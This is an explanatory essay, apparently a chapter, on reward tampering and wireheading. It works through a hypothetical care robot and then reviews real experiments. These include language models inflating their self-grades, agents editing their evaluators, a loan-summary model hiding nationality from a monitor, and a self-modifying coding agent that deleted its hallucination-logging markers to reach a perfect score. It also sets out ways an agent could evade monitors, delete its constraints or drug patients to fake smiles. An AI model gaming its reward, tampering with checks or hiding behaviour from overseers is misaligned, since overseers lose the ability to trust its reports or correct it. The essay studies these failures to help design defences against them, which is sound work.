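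In another version, both parents are certain to say "doctor". The agent avoids them and goes for the money. It expects 4.9 under its mixed reward function but gets −0.1 under the correct one.

A care robot that starts with a weight of 0.5 could behave the same way. If it knows that its patient is smiling out of politeness, it scores 0.7 if it doesn't ask the nurse but only 0.4 if she tells it to trust the concept. Its failure to ask would not appear in a log of the arbiter's settings.

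The paper proves that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a result that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the agent accept such a result.

It also proves that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that produces the same behaviour, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. For the coin flip, the counterpart could set the right weight to 1.5 in worlds where the nurse and the coin would both favour the cue, −0.5 where both would favour the concept, and 0.5 where they would disagree. A robot that heard the nurse say "trust the cue" would average 1.5 and 0.5 and get a weight of 1, as before. But no designer would call 1.5 the right share for the cue signal. Besides making the process uninfluenceable, designers need to check that the robot is learning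 about the facts they had in mind.

An uninfluenceable learning process can still learn the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), a post introducing the paper, uses the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If it asks a random guard and believes the answer, it is learning properly in the technical sense, although it may end up believing the liar. If it must first identify the honest guard with certainty, it can manipulate the process by never becoming quite certain, or by taking control of the honest guard before it is certain. A care robot that must first establish which nurse is reliable could manipulate its learning in the same way.

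An uninfluenceable learning process protects the settings, but the agent can still manipulate the inputs. A commenter on the post gives the example of a reward function that always counts smiles. It is unriggable because there is nothing to learn, yet the agent still has a strong incentive to drug people into smiling. Likewise, if the care robot correctly learns that w should be 1 for a certain patient, it can score well by faking that patient's smile.

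### Learning the settings directly

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In the first, direct learning, the robot tries to perform well according to the settings its designers intended, and it infers those settings from evidence from people. In principle, the design could omit the actual arbiter, because the robot needs only its beliefs about the right settings.

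The designers have to specify the initial probability of each setting and how likely each piece of evidence would be if that setting were right. Suppose both signals are equally likely to be the one to trust, and a nurse who is asked honestly names the right one 90% of the time. If she says "trust the cue", the robot's probability that the cue is the right signal to trust rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The leading question gets that answer whichever signal is right, so the probability stays at 0.5. The robot therefore has no reason to ask it, and doing so would waste a chance to learn something.

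This works only if the robot knows how the leading question affects the answer. If the designers told it to treat every answer as 90% reliable, a leading question would also raise the probability to 0.9. If another part of the robot accurately predicted how nurses answer, the robot could plan to ask the leading question in order to raise the probability, and the process would be riggable again.

The robot can't correct such a mistake from experience, because it never observes the right settings and so can't see how often the nurse's answers match them. One proposal is to assume that people act more or less rationally towards the intended task. Everitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't cover tampered evidence, because a manipulated person's answers may not be rational.

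A wrong assumption can also make the robot ignore a correction. If its designers overestimate how often tired technicians press the wrong button, the robot may dismiss a change made at night as a slip. If the change was a deliberate correction, the robot would keep using the wrong settings while believing it was doing what the designers wanted.

A direct learner does have an incentive to learn, however. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions similar to those for current-arbiter evaluation, the only instrumental goal the learner can have for the evidence is to make the evidence more informative. In their grid with rocks and diamonds, the learner goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's update is trustworthy.

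This eagerness could be a problem for the user. The paper's example is an agent that forcefully interrogates people about their preferences. If the care robot got a second independent answer that agreed with the first, the probability that the answer is right would rise from 0.9 to about 0.99. The robot would so have some reason to wake another nurse at 3 a.m., and an arbiter that scores only the patient's condition leaves the nurse's sleep out of the score.

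If answering a question brings the nurse into the room, the assumptions fail, and the robot may ask questions just to get her help.

A robot that treats the right settings as a fact to be learned can plan for corrections it hasn't received yet. If it thinks later evidence may count against tablets that are dangerous to stop suddenly, it has a reason not to start a patient on them.

### The settings the arbiter would have had

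The second method uses the settings that the arbiter would have had if the robot had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximize whatever reward function is written in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own. The designers could instead tell it to maximize the function that the envelope would have contained if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

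More generally, the designers choose a fixed safe policy, a way of behaving that isn't optimized for reward. For each possible world, the robot works out which settings the original learning process would have produced if the robot had followed this policy, and treats those as the right settings in that world. This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

A care robot's safe policy might be to stand at its charging dock, pass on its sensor readings and ask the nurse one standard question every Monday. If the robot instead asked her a leading question on Tuesday, that wouldn't change what she would have said under the safe policy.

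The choice of safe policy can determine whose judgement counts. In the career grid, the safe policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition. If the safe policy had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct instead. When the parents' answers were independent, the counterfactual agent went to the mother and earned 5.0 on average. The standard agent asked the father, who was closer. It expected to earn 5.2 but got 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer.

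According to Everitt and colleagues, the robot can learn from experience how people update the arbiter, so the designers don't have to specify how likely each answer is under each setting. This works as long as people would respond the same way under the safe policy. But the robot then has to predict events that never happened, and both this method and direct learning can take a lot of computation.

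A counterfactual robot may also ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the safe policy. This can exclude corrections that respond to the robot's own misbehaviour. Suppose the robot learns to tell a joke just before each reading, and a technician notices and lowers the weight of the cue signal. Under the safe policy, the robot would have told no jokes and the technician would have left the weight alone, so the robot keeps using the old weight.

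The imagined history may also become less relevant over time. If the robot had stood at its dock for six months, its patient might be in much worse health, and technicians might have chosen settings to suit a patient in that condition. The designers could restart the imagined history from the real situation every month, but then the robot could influence the starting point. Both problems are inferences from the method, not results in the papers.

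The robot could also still pressure people. It no longer benefits from changing the nurse's answer, but it may still benefit from finding out what she would have said.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to get a great deal right in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with an agent that ignores future changes to its learning process when it plans. If the learning went wrong, the designers could replace it with a process that simply returned the arbiter's current settings, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

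### Checking the reward against beliefs about value

A third design keeps the reward signal and restricts what the agent may do. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that uses reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. Using reward this way isn't enough on its own to prevent tampering.

This example adapts one of theirs about chess. Every evening, a nurse enters a score for the patient's condition on a tablet, and the robot receives it as reward. The robot thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the right weight is 0, so that only the concept signal k matters, and a 1/3 chance that it is 1, so that only the cue signal c matters. Honest care makes both signals 0.7. Sedating the patient makes c = 1 and k = 0.2, so the nurse should enter 0.2 if the right weight is 0, and 1 if it is 1. The robot can also make the tablet always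 show 1.

| Action | Expected reward | Allowed by the constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest care | 0.7 | Yes |
| Sedate the patient | 0.47 | Yes |
| Sedate the patient and fix the tablet at 1 | 1 | No |

Without a constraint, the robot chooses the last action. A sedated patient can score 1 only if the right weight is 1, so the robot would conclude that only smiles matter and that it had done perfectly. It would have arranged its evidence to support the easiest goal. Everitt and Hutter prove that this happens generally. After receiving a reward, the agent rules out every utility function inconsistent with it, so it expects the utility to equal the reward. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as maximizing expected reward.

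Their solution is to allow an action only if two predictions agree. For every state, s, that the action might lead to and every possible reward, r, it requires

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

B is the probability that the agent will observe that reward, and C is the probability implied by its beliefs about the right utility function. If the robot sedates the patient and fixes the tablet, it is certain to observe a 1. But its beliefs about value imply only a 1/3 chance of a 1, so the constraint rules the action out.

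Among the allowed actions, the observed reward cancels out of the calculation, and the agent chooses by its current beliefs about utility. It can still learn from the rewards it later receives. The paper compares this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

The designers have to make B and C agree when nobody has tampered, and the paper suggests using a few situations in which they are sure nobody has. They don't have to list every form of tampering or find the agent's beliefs about its own sensors. In a toy experiment with ten possible utility functions, two well-chosen situations were enough. An ordinary agent always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent recovered the right beliefs about utility, and under most settings only untampered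 states passed its check.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and extending it to a series of actions was an open question. The proof also assumes that the right utility function doesn't depend on the state. In the earlier example, reversing the nurse's answer worked because her answer did depend on the patient.

Much like the arbiter, the constraint checks a simple channel against the agent's learned beliefs about value and treats disagreement as a sign of tampering. The arbiter compares readings and withholds reward after the action, while the constraint compares predictions and rules out the action beforehand. This is an improvement because the robot never gets to try the fake. But the constraint would probably need similar protection, for reasons the paper doesn't cover.

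One reason is that learned predictions will rarely match exactly, so a practical version would need some tolerance, and that tolerance is another disagreement threshold. Everitt and Hutter ask how sensitive their results are to approximate agreement. In the tablet example, suppose the two probabilities are allowed to differ by up to 0.3. The robot could sedate the patient and tamper with the tablet just enough to raise the chance of a 1 from 0.33 to 0.63. Its expected reward would be 0.71, slightly more than it would get from honest care.

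The robot could also change the beliefs behind C. If it persuaded itself that smiles are all that matters, its beliefs would predict a 1 for the sedated patient, and the fixed tablet would pass the check. As with the arbiter, falsifying both sides removes the disagreement.

The robot could also delete the constraint. If it edits this part of its code on an evening when the patient is resting comfortably, the edit need not affect that evening's score, so B and C would still agree and the check would allow it. By the next evening, nothing would stop the robot from tampering with the tablet. Without the constraint it is an ordinary reward maximizer, so it would also have a motive, since tampering earns 1 instead of 0.7. To prevent this, the robot would have to apply today's constraint to everything it might do later, or the designers would have to put the constraint where the robot can't edit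 it.

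## Putting the arbiter out of the agent's reach

Each design so far can fail if the robot can get at the part that protects it. The obvious remedy is to put the arbiter outside the robot's influence, which can mean at least four things:

- **Write protection:** the robot can't edit the arbiter's weight, threshold or code.
- **Frozen settings:** the robot's experience doesn't retrain the arbiter.
- **Independent feedback:** the robot's actions don't affect the information that people or programs use to set the arbiter.
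- **Protected inputs:** the robot can't shape what the arbiter reads.

A design can have one of these and lack the others. The robot that gradually increased a faked smile retrained its threshold without editing anything. The robot that invented a patient's facial paralysis corrupted the feedback, and a technician then entered the wrong settings. The robot that drugged its patient changed only the inputs.

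### Locks and signatures

Designers could write-protect the arbiter by running it on a separate computer that only sends scores to the robot. They could also make the arbiter reject any new weight or threshold that lacks a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. To tamper with the arbiter, the robot would then have to steal the key, trick someone who has it, or find a flaw in the computer.

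Everitt and colleagues mention isolating or encrypting the reward process to prevent tampering. They don't expect this to keep working as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Byrnes has a similar doubt about using cybersecurity to protect the updater that edits an agent's desires. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he finds it more promising to get the agent to endorse the updater. Both state the doubt briefly, and neither estimates how capable an agent would have to be to get around such defences.

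The lock would have to protect the arbiter's score as well as the arbiter. A robot that can't alter the arbiter might still replace the score before it reaches the learning algorithm that adjusts the robot's desires.

Signatures also can't show that a message is true. If the camera signs its images, the arbiter can verify that an image came from the camera, but the camera will also sign an image of a photograph held in front of its lens. A signature on the concept signal would prove only that the robot sent it.

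Giving the arbiter its own sensors can even strengthen the agent's motive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it uses them to plan. If the arbiter has a separate sealed camera, the care robot can cover that camera and still see where it is going.

Isolation may still be worth having as one layer among several because it makes tampering take longer, though this argument is an inference that neither source makes. Over 1,000 readings, editing the comparator earned 970 and honest care earned 700, because the edit took only 30 readings. If isolation raised that to 300 readings, the edit would earn at most 700, and any chance of getting caught would make it the worse choice.

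A lock also guards against accidental changes, such as a robot wiping its threshold while clearing its memory. Even a weak lock would prevent that, since the robot isn't trying to get past it.

A lock on the arbiter may be most useful early in training, when the robot is still fairly incapable and the lock can give it more time to learn to endorse correction. The lock gives no assurance about what happens once the robot is capable enough to open it.

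### Settings fixed in advance

Designers could instead choose the weight and threshold before the robot starts work and never let the robot adjust them. In Byrnes's theory, the genome does something similar by building inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that help determine reward. Fixed settings would defeat the gradually increasing fake smile, because the threshold wouldn't shift in response to it.

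A fixed circuit can still contain a value that the agent's own thoughts change. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says the inborn circuit behind compassion has a parameter for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. If it flips to "enemy", the person's suffering starts to seem good. The observer's physiological arousal, which roughly tracks how important the other person seems, multiplies sympathy.

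Both values work somewhat like the arbiter's weight. Evolution fixed the circuit, but a person can still change the values by coming to see a friend differently. An arbiter would have the same weakness if its permanent code gave the cue signal less weight whenever the robot believed a patient couldn't smile.

Truly constant settings avoid this, but they don't suit every patient. Someone has to change them for the patient with facial paralysis, and that person will probably rely on the robot's reports. Constant settings also don't stop the robot from overwriting them or faking a smile.

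### A detector that learns only when someone is there

The concept signal is harder to fix in advance, because the robot has to learn what it means for a patient to be well. Byrnes proposes that people have an inborn signal for thinking about another person, and that a predictor like the one for hidden spiders feeds this signal, so that it also responds when they think about a friend who is far away.

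A designer could borrow this idea by adding a gate that lets the predictor update only while a simple detector senses a real person. Suppose a distress detector outputs 1 when a suffering patient is in view and 0 when nobody is. A predictor that trained on everything would learn to output 0 for a suffering patient in the next room. With the gate, the predictor doesn't update while the robot is away from the patient, so it can still output 1 when the patient is suffering out of view.

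The gate also prevents a robot from retraining the predictor by imagining happy patients while alone. But it doesn't control what the robot looks at while a patient is present. A robot that visits only after the patient has taken painkillers would gradually teach the predictor that this patient is usually comfortable.

The gate's detector itself relies on a crude cue, so a mannequin might open the gate. The robot might also keep the gate closed, much as Byrnes suggests people can avoid the inborn signal for "person" by concentrating on someone's deformities instead of their face.

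*Reward Function Design* discusses such limits on how an agent's desires change. Constant training can fit desires so closely to the reward function that the agent exploits the function's errors. The example given is an AI that kidnaps people's families to force them to give it positive feedback. *Reward Function Design* suggests that stopping all updates after a set time seems too crude, but that preventing certain updates in certain situations might help. It warns that this would bring other problems; for instance, what the agent ends up wanting could depend on the order in which it learned things.

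### Asking about a different action

Another approach is to leave the agent able to corrupt its feedback but try to keep it from learning to do so. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions at each step, independently and with the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks an overseer about the other. The overseer gives an approval score that takes into account the action's long-term consequences, and the learning algorithm applies the score to the action the agent asked about.

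Suppose the care robot is equally likely to look after its patient, which deserves an approval score of 0.7, or to press a button, which deserves 0.2. Pressing the button adds 1 to the next approval score.

| Action the robot asks about | Score if it asks about the action it takes | Average score with decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Look after the patient | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Press the button | 1.2 | 0.7 |

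If the robot always asks about the action it has just taken, it learns to press the button. With decoupling, it presses the button half the time, whichever action it asks about. This raises both averages by 0.5, so looking after the patient still has the higher average.

In general, the robot observes

A(q) + b

where A(q) is the overseer's true approval of the action in question, q, and b is the amount that tampering adds. Since the robot draws q separately from the action it takes, b has the same average for every q. Adding the same amount to every action's score doesn't make any action more attractive than another. Uesato and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the average update is the same as with honest approval.

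The assumption is that tampering affects every question equally, and the paper acknowledges that many realistic kinds of tampering don't. For example, if the arbiter supplied the approval, loosening both of its settings would raise the score for a blatantly faked smile from 0 to 1 but leave honest care at 0.7. If the settings were loose more than 70% of the time, the fake would score higher on average than honest care, even with decoupling.

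Uesato and colleagues tested their method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent's feedback depends on the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change its score by moving them. In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 point each, then stood on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

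| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

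Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental.

Much of the improvement came before decoupling. The agents with ordinary approval looked only one step ahead, and this already reduced tampering from 78% to 26% or 18%. They didn't seek out the blocks, but they moved any they came across. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by at least half. The results are averages of two training runs, and the overseer was a neural network trained on the true rewards, which would make fewer mistakes than a human overseer.

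The researchers first trained a network to detect tampering, and it caught every tampering episode by an agent it hadn't seen. They then penalized a new agent when the detector suspected tampering, and ended the episode if the detector put the probability above 50%. Eventually the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode. The arbiter's threshold is also a detector that the robot trains against, so good performance on fakes from an untrained robot would be little evidence of how it will perform later.

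### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* also trains the agent only on the reward for its current step, so later reward from faked smiles can't reinforce tampering now. The immediate reward could combine the arbiter's output with the overseer's approval. *MONA* compares this training with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests so that poor programs would pass. With one-step training, it received less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.

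The second experiment resembles a setup in which an arbiter reads a report. A model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always agreed with the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

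The model with ordinary training rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. It had learned to write summaries that conveyed nationality without triggering the monitor. The one-step model scored about as well as the permitted information allowed, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model with ordinary training still left them out, so the penalty was probably not the reason it did so.

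The third experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 at every step. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box to score with both. The one-step agent pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but some planning lengths still gave good results without tampering.

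Tampering can still benefit the agent within a single step, so the length of a step matters. If designers score the care robot once a day, it can loosen its threshold in the morning and fake smiles all afternoon within one step. The paper recommends making each step no longer than the overseer can evaluate accurately. The method also removes only the incentive that comes from this training, and a model might have other reasons to tamper.

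Another drawback is that the robot won't learn good long-term strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. If a new exercise routine would help patients in a way no nurse expected, a one-step robot would have no reason to try it. The January 2025 paper advised against using the method on the systems of that time and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

### A concept reader on a frozen copy

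An overseer is expensive, so designers might want a program to do the judging. *MONA* tested one seemingly sensible way to do this in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, made the loan decision for each summary, and the result served as approval for the summary. The trained model could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it still learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality. *MONA* concludes that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

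This result is a reason for caution about protecting the concept signal, k, in a similar way, by running a probe on a frozen copy of the robot's network. A probe is a small program that reads a concept from a neural network's internal activity, and the arbiter could get k from one. If the probe read the robot's own network instead, any change to that network might change the probe's output.

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, says in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that it used such a probe to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. The probe's readings of the frozen copy served as the model's reward in training. According to Goodfire, this kept working over billions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The essay gives no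 figures for these results.

A frozen copy would solve the care robot's problem with the belief format, because further training couldn't change the order in which the copy stores "well" and "unwell". It would also make rationalizing harder, since the robot could persuade itself that a miserable patient was fine without persuading the copy.

The robot can still influence the information the copy receives. If the copy reads the robot's notes, the robot can learn to write notes that produce a high k, much as the model in the loan task learned to write its summaries. Giving the copy the raw sensor data would help, but the robot would still choose where to point its camera.

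The copy also goes out of date. Suppose a patient starts a medicine that causes harmless drowsiness, and the patient's smile scores 0.8. The robot has learned about the medicine and rates the patient at 0.8, but the copy counts the drowsiness as illness and outputs 0.4. The gap between the smile score and the copy's output is 0.4, so the arbiter withholds reward for good care. The designers could replace the copy every month, but each new copy would include whatever the robot had learned to believe since the last one.

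### The input that can't be cut off

None of these proposals fully protects what the arbiter reads.

| Proposal | Write protection | Frozen settings | Independent feedback | Protected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Yes, while the lock holds | No | No | No |
| Settings fixed in advance | No | Yes | Yes, as no feedback sets them | No |
| Detector with a gate | No | Only while the gate is closed | Only while the gate is closed | No |
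| Decoupled approval | No | No | No, but the robot doesn't learn to corrupt it if tampering affects all questions equally | No |
| One-step training with approval | No | No | No, but the robot has no incentive to corrupt later feedback | No |
| Concept reader on a frozen copy | Only with a lock | Yes, until someone replaces the copy | Yes, until someone replaces the copy | Partly: the robot's beliefs can't change the copy, but its notes and camera can |

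Designers can combine the first three protections, for example by fixing the settings in advance and keeping them on an isolated computer. The arbiter's inputs are harder to protect, because the concept signal is supposed to express what the robot itself understands. Using a frozen copy of the robot's concepts makes the signal harder to corrupt, but the signal then expresses an older understanding. If designers removed everything the robot had learned, the arbiter would have nothing to compare the cue with.

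Making the arbiter smarter doesn't remove the difficulty. The care robot's arbiter only subtracts one number from another, so it can't detect whether k still represents the patient's health or now represents the robot's confidence that the nurse will be pleased. According to Everitt and colleagues, rewarding an agent for its beliefs prevents input tampering only if the reward function interprets those beliefs accurately. Otherwise the agent may find belief states that the function misinterprets. They add that if the agent doesn't tamper with its predictive model, its beliefs have a stable relationship to the world, so interpreting them correctly is possible at least in principle.

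A more sophisticated arbiter could investigate why the signals disagree. If the patient isn't smiling, it could check for facial paralysis and accept the disagreement if the evidence is good. But the robot supplies much of that evidence and can learn which explanations the arbiter accepts. *MONA* notes a similar risk with human overseers, who may be more likely to approve a bad action if the agent explains it before they score it. A simple arbiter can't evaluate explanations, so it rejects true ones along with false ones.

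The arbiter could also read a record of what the robot has done. If the log showed that the robot had given the patient a sedative just before the smile, the arbiter wouldn't need access to the robot's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function with the full history of actions and observations can in principle avoid input tampering, if some fixed way of acting reliably performs the task. Such a function could reward only an agent that had acted in exactly that way. But if designers knew the right way to act, programming it directly would usually be easier. A practical arbiter would have to recognize good care in a history it had never seen, which again requires it to understand the concept.

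### Training on what the reader finds

An arbiter with a concept reader rewards the robot partly for what its network contains. In 2026, AI safety researchers debated whether anyone should train AI systems this way.

Byrnes calls the practice interpretability-in-the-loop training. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* begins with two well-known objections. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it "the most forbidden technique" because it destroys people's ability to find out when a model is misbehaving. Byrnes agrees with both objections for language models, unless interpretability tools someday become good enough to detect every problematic thought.

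He thinks a brain-like agent could be different because it stores its beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Prediction errors about the world correct its beliefs, while reward changes its desires. A concept reader takes the beliefs as input and helps determine the reward, but the reward doesn't directly change those beliefs.

If the care robot worked this way, the arbiter's output would change how much the robot wanted various things. The robot's judgement that a patient was unwell would change only when it made wrong predictions about the patient. A language model has no such separation, because the same training adjusts the whole network.

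In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes describes two ways the agent could learn to evade the reader. If the agent already has a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the reader, the reward didn't create that plan, but if the agent happens to try it and escapes punishment, the learning algorithm will make it try the plan more often. A plan that partly avoids the reader may also earn slightly more than one that doesn't avoid it at all, and the agent could improve on it step by step. Byrnes still considers this much less hopeless than the case of language models, because the reward can't directly rearrange the agent's beliefs.

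A commenter suggested that the brain's reader works well because an accurate idea of other people's feelings is useful for many other purposes. Byrnes replied that a person can keep the accurate idea while the reader stops responding to it. He thinks this happens with some autistic adults who find innate social reactions, such as the one to eye contact, overwhelming. They learn in early childhood, he says, to direct their attention to avoid triggering these reactions, but they still understand when someone is angry. For the arbiter, this would mean that k could lose its connection to what the robot knows even if the robot never deceived itself.

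Building the separation into a neural network is also an open problem. Another commenter proposed sending the reader's training signal only to the parts of the network that hold desires. Such parts may not exist, and a network forced to have them may perform worse than others.

Goodfire is more optimistic. It agrees that a model will learn to fool a naively used probe, but reports that fairly simple changes, including the frozen copy, have kept working in its experiments. Its general principle is to avoid working against what the model is learning from the data. For example, if a piece of training text requires a concept, deleting the network's usual direction for that concept eventually fails because the network learns another way to express it.

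*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* makes a more cautious case. It argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that experiments should determine whether a model's internals are a worse proxy than its outputs. Retraining the probe during training seems riskier than leaving it unchanged. If designers leave it unchanged, they can probably train a new probe afterwards that still works. If they retrain it regularly, say every 100 steps, the model may learn to represent things in ways that no probe of that type can read, though retraining would probably also make the method more effective at changing the model. An arbiter's designers might therefore have to choose between a concept reader that works well during training and a robot they can still inspect afterwards.

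The strongest objection in the comments is that people need a detector that has never influenced training. If designers train against a model's internals and the warning signs disappear, the problem may be gone, or the model may have learned to hide it. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. The training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while the tests can be slow and thorough. Goodfire concedes that both sets may rely on the same assumptions about how networks store information, so a model that learns to get past one might also get past the other.

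For the care robot, this would mean using one concept reader for the arbiter and another that never affects reward. If the designers retrained the robot every time it failed the test, the second reader would be less independent than it looks, because over enough attempts they would be selecting for robots that passed, whether or not those robots judged their patients' health well.

The commenter who made the objection also worried that companies may assume a method doesn't cause models to hide things unless someone shows that it does. The researcher replied that such hiding would be easy to demonstrate, and that finding out how dangerous these methods are is a high priority.

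## What tests of existing systems show

The care robot is imaginary, but many real AI systems can influence the scores that people use to train or judge them. Experiments on these systems suggest when they do so and which defences help. None of them has an arbiter like the robot's, so matching their behaviour to the robot's parts is an inference.

### Models that grade their own work

A model has almost complete control over its reward when that reward is the grade it gives itself. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review is positive, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. In each of 500 rounds, the model answered, received a reward and learned from it.

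In the control condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward, and the model gave no grade. In the other two conditions, the model graded each of its answers between 0 and 1. This grade set the reward in one of them, while accuracy still set it in the other.

When its own grade was the reward, Llama gave its summaries nearly full marks and earned a reward of about 0.95, but its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control condition. Its grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. For film reviews, the excess was about 0.20 when the grades set the reward and close to zero or negative when they didn't. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can learn a task while inflating its grades.

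Some of the 0.55 may come from the accuracy measure. The researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low. This limitation can't explain why the excess was so much larger when the grade set the reward.

Africa and Ting also consider a case where this kind of manipulation always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. They prove that an agent that maximizes its total reward then loses at least 1 − r by choosing honest work even once. The proof assumes that the manipulation is always available and takes no extra time. These assumptions hold for a model that only has to write down a number, but not for a care robot that needs 30 readings to edit its comparator.

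The self-graded models were equivalent to an arbiter with a weight of 0 and a threshold of 1, so only the concept signal counted. They falsified that signal and did not need to change the settings. A threshold of 0.3 would have rejected their gap of 0.92, but it would also have rejected the gap of 0.55 in models that gained nothing from their grades. An arbiter for language models would therefore have to cope with ordinary overconfidence, and its designers might be tempted to do this by loosening the threshold.

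Ignoring the grade when calculating reward may not stop more capable models from inflating it. Africa and Ting warn that a situationally aware model, one that understands its own circumstances, could realize that its grades affect whether people trust it, deploy it or train on its answers. It might inflate its grades for those reasons, and this experiment couldn't detect that. Similarly, a care robot might inflate its concept signal even while that signal had zero weight, if it knew that technicians would look at the signal when choosing the next weight.

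### Editing the scorer or its records

Agents that can open and change files have more ways to influence a score. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language-model agents build and improve machine-learning programs. The agents can edit the code that evaluates their work because it is in the same workspace. The benchmark records which files an agent opens and changes, and compares the agent's reported score with a trusted one.

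Attempts to tamper with the evaluator were common when the agents behaved naturally. Locking the evaluator eliminated these attempts and required limited extra computation. This is the closest match to comparator editing, and it is direct evidence that write protection works on some current agents. It doesn't show that a lock would hold against an agent determined to get past it. The benchmark separately tracks whether test data leaks into an agent's training data, which could produce a misleading score without any tampering with the evaluator.

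A program that rewrites itself gives a clearer example of hiding evidence from a scorer. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical relative of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that uses tests where the original required proofs. It starts with one coding agent, which modifies its own code to produce a new version. The system tests the new version and keeps it in an archive if it can still edit code. It then picks another version to modify, favouring those with high scores. The language model inside the agents never changes. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on a standard coding benchmark, up from 20%.

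In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its agents. The language model sometimes wrote fake tool output, such as a list of passed tests, without running the tool. To catch this, the agent's code added special markers to its log whenever it used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the scorer counted this as a hallucination. An agent could score between 0 and 2.

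Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 by reducing the hallucinations. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem, by removing the code that logged the markers. Its instructions had told it not to change them. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and this one never edited those functions, but removing the logging left them with nothing to detect.

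This resembles input tampering more than comparator editing. A care robot could do something similar by deleting the record of a sedative before the arbiter reads the log. The scorer treated a lack of evidence as a good result, and an arbiter would have the same weakness if it counted a missing cue signal as agreement. It could instead withhold reward whenever either signal is missing, though the robot would then earn nothing for good care while the patient was out of view.

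The agent may not have intended to cheat. A comment in its code describes the change as a move from text markers to a structured format, so it could have been routine cleanup that happened to raise the score. It still counts as tampering because it broke a condition the designers had stated. Zhang and colleagues also found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the scoring functions, although the paper gives no rates. This suggests that agents sometimes used what they knew about the scorer.

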